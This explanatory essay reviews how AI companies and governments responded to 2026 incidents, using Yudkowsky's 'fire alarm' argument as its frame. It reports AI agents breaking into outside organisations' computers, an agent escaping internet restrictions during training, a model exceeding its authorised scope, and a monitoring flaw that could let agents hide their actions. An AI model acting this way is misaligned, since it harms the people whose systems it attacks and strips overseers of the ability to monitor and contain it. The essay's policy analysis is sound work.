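Version 3.0 also dropped all reference to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing as a possible threat. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have thought such operations unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within two months, Anthropic's models had begun breaking into other organisations' computers during tests. None of the break-ins was a catastrophe, so Anthropic may have been right, but its policy was built around catastrophic risks and gave it little guidance on how to respond to the break-ins.

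### Smoke without an alarm

Anthropic had hoped that a clear sign of danger would bring the industry together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued years earlier in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no such sign would come. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Of the eight groups of three, five did nothing, even as the smoke made them cough. If each student in a group had been as likely to respond as a student alone, at least one would have responded about 98% of the time.

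Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw only calm faces. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke. Everybody hears it and knows everybody else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky thought there would be many signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was approaching, but none that people would agree was a warning. When a computer does something impressive, people can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked. Many did so after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and with good reason, because its methods were of little use for anything else. Experts may also not notice how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years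 later. Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly wouldn't do within two years. After a silence, the panel gave two tentative answers.

The events of 2026 support one part of this argument. GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's supporting software, almost completely solved ARC-AGI-3, which might have seemed like an alarm. But the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and researchers kept arguing about what the result meant.

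The part about embarrassment fits recent events less well. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* notes that the 2026 break-ins intensified the debate about whether AI development should slow down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". The three are rivals with a great deal of money at stake, and they evidently didn't expect to be embarrassed by taking this position in public.

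Others did not treat the break-ins as a warning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. So the break-ins made it acceptable to call for caution, but they didn't produce agreement that caution was necessary.

Yudkowsky also predicted that people wouldn't feel free to say that AGI might be ten years away until very shortly before it arrived. Many respected researchers have been giving such estimates for years. Either he overestimated the social pressure or AGI is now very close, and we can't tell which from how openly people talk about it.

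A commenter on his essay suggested that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If so, people might be able to create an alarm by agreeing on a warning sign and practising the response. Threshold commitments serve roughly this purpose. Anthropic's experience suggests that test scores make poor alarms because they are too easy to dispute. A break-in may work better because it has a date and a victim, but by then some harm has already happened.

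Another warning had come in February, in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio said that several dangers, including early signs of deception and cheating by advanced models, had been only theoretical until the past year. He thought that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that governments now had to respond. The largest pauses came only after the break-ins that summer.

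### What companies and governments did in 2026

The table gives the main responses from August to October 2026. "Binding" means that the law required the response or could enforce it.

| Warning | Responder | Response | Binding? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level (threshold) | OpenAI | Paused internal work without tighter controls, then limited access to Astra's full cyber abilities | No | Work stopped until it met the controls; the access limits applied from Astra's release in September |
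| Break-in at Hugging Face (incident) | OpenAI | Paused some training and held back its largest planned run | No | Two weeks for the pause; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Break-ins at three organisations (incident) | Anthropic | Halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training | No | Several weeks |
| An agent reached the internet during training (incident) | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | No | From late September to 1 October |
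| GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond what it was allowed to do (internal tests) | OpenAI | Shelved the planned October release | No | OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| General concern about advanced AI | United States and China | Agreed on a channel for AI incidents and further talks | No | Announced on 25 September; next talks due by November |
| General concern about advanced AI | White House and six companies | Signed an accord on internal controls and audits | No | Signed on 29 September with no legal force |
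| General concern about advanced AI | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigated several developers | Yes, it can demand evidence | Began before OpenAI linked itself to the Hugging Face attack; confirmed on 30 September |

Only the first response clearly followed from a threshold. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, it also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It did so more than three weeks before concluding that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI was therefore using a buffer, much as Karnofsky had recommended, by acting while it was still uncertain.

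The longer interruptions to training followed incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). None of the published danger levels had required either company to pause. The levels mostly concerned how a model could help a criminal, but the immediate problem was that the companies had failed to contain their own agents.

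OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits neither group. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. This finding came from a test, but OpenAI's 2025 framework had no level for this kind of behaviour. The company may have learned from the summer's break-ins what such behaviour could lead to. If so, those incidents improved its response to a later warning, before the new model had harmed anyone.

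Governments mostly chose voluntary measures. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, under which companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). These provisions mainly cover who checks compliance, which is the last step of a threshold commitment. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

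The channel between the United States and China could be useful in an emergency. For example, if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other, its government could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The United States called the wider talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them an AI dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

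The FTC has compulsory powers, but its investigation was not a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. An official action that follows a warning is not necessarily a response to it.

The European Union has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request information from a developer and require it to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Fines of this size give a company good reason to answer a request for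 information, though the request alone doesn't make a model safer.

US authorities can also compel AI companies to act. The federal government had earlier suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and California later sued OpenAI. But no law required the companies to stop training in August or September, and no official had to approve the restart.

### Did the system work?

Someone who thinks it did can point out that companies repeatedly stopped valuable work without a court order. Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any leading developer would pause alone for a significant time because of a policy like Anthropic's. He may still be right, since these pauses were short and mostly followed incidents. But he had also feared that if a company slowed down alone, people would think it was raising a false alarm. OpenAI's pauses don't seem to have had that effect,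 perhaps because everyone could see what had prompted them.

OpenAI also used the September pause well. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access before restarting. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression program, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They have now released one, which makes many systems unconnected to OpenAI safer.

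The counterargument is that the August pauses didn't prevent the next escape. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, and 23 days later, on 20 September, an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI contained the agent, and the incident was far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, so the August work may have helped. Still, the company had evidently restarted before it had blocked every way around its restrictions.

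Outsiders also had little chance to check the repairs. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that the best-known incidents were a small part of the problem.

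Both arguments have some force, because one concerns stopping and the other concerns restarting. Companies noticed a problem and stopped, which many people had doubted they would do. They were less convincing about when it was safe to start again. OpenAI said in September that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it alone decided whether it had met that condition. It was also losing time to its competitors every day it waited.

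A threshold commitment could also cover the restart. A developer could promise that after a serious escape it will not resume the affected training until an outside evaluator has tried and failed to repeat the escape. This would take longer, and evaluators are scarce. If the check had added two weeks to the September pause, OpenAI would have restarted on 15 October, still a week before METR and Redwood published their findings.
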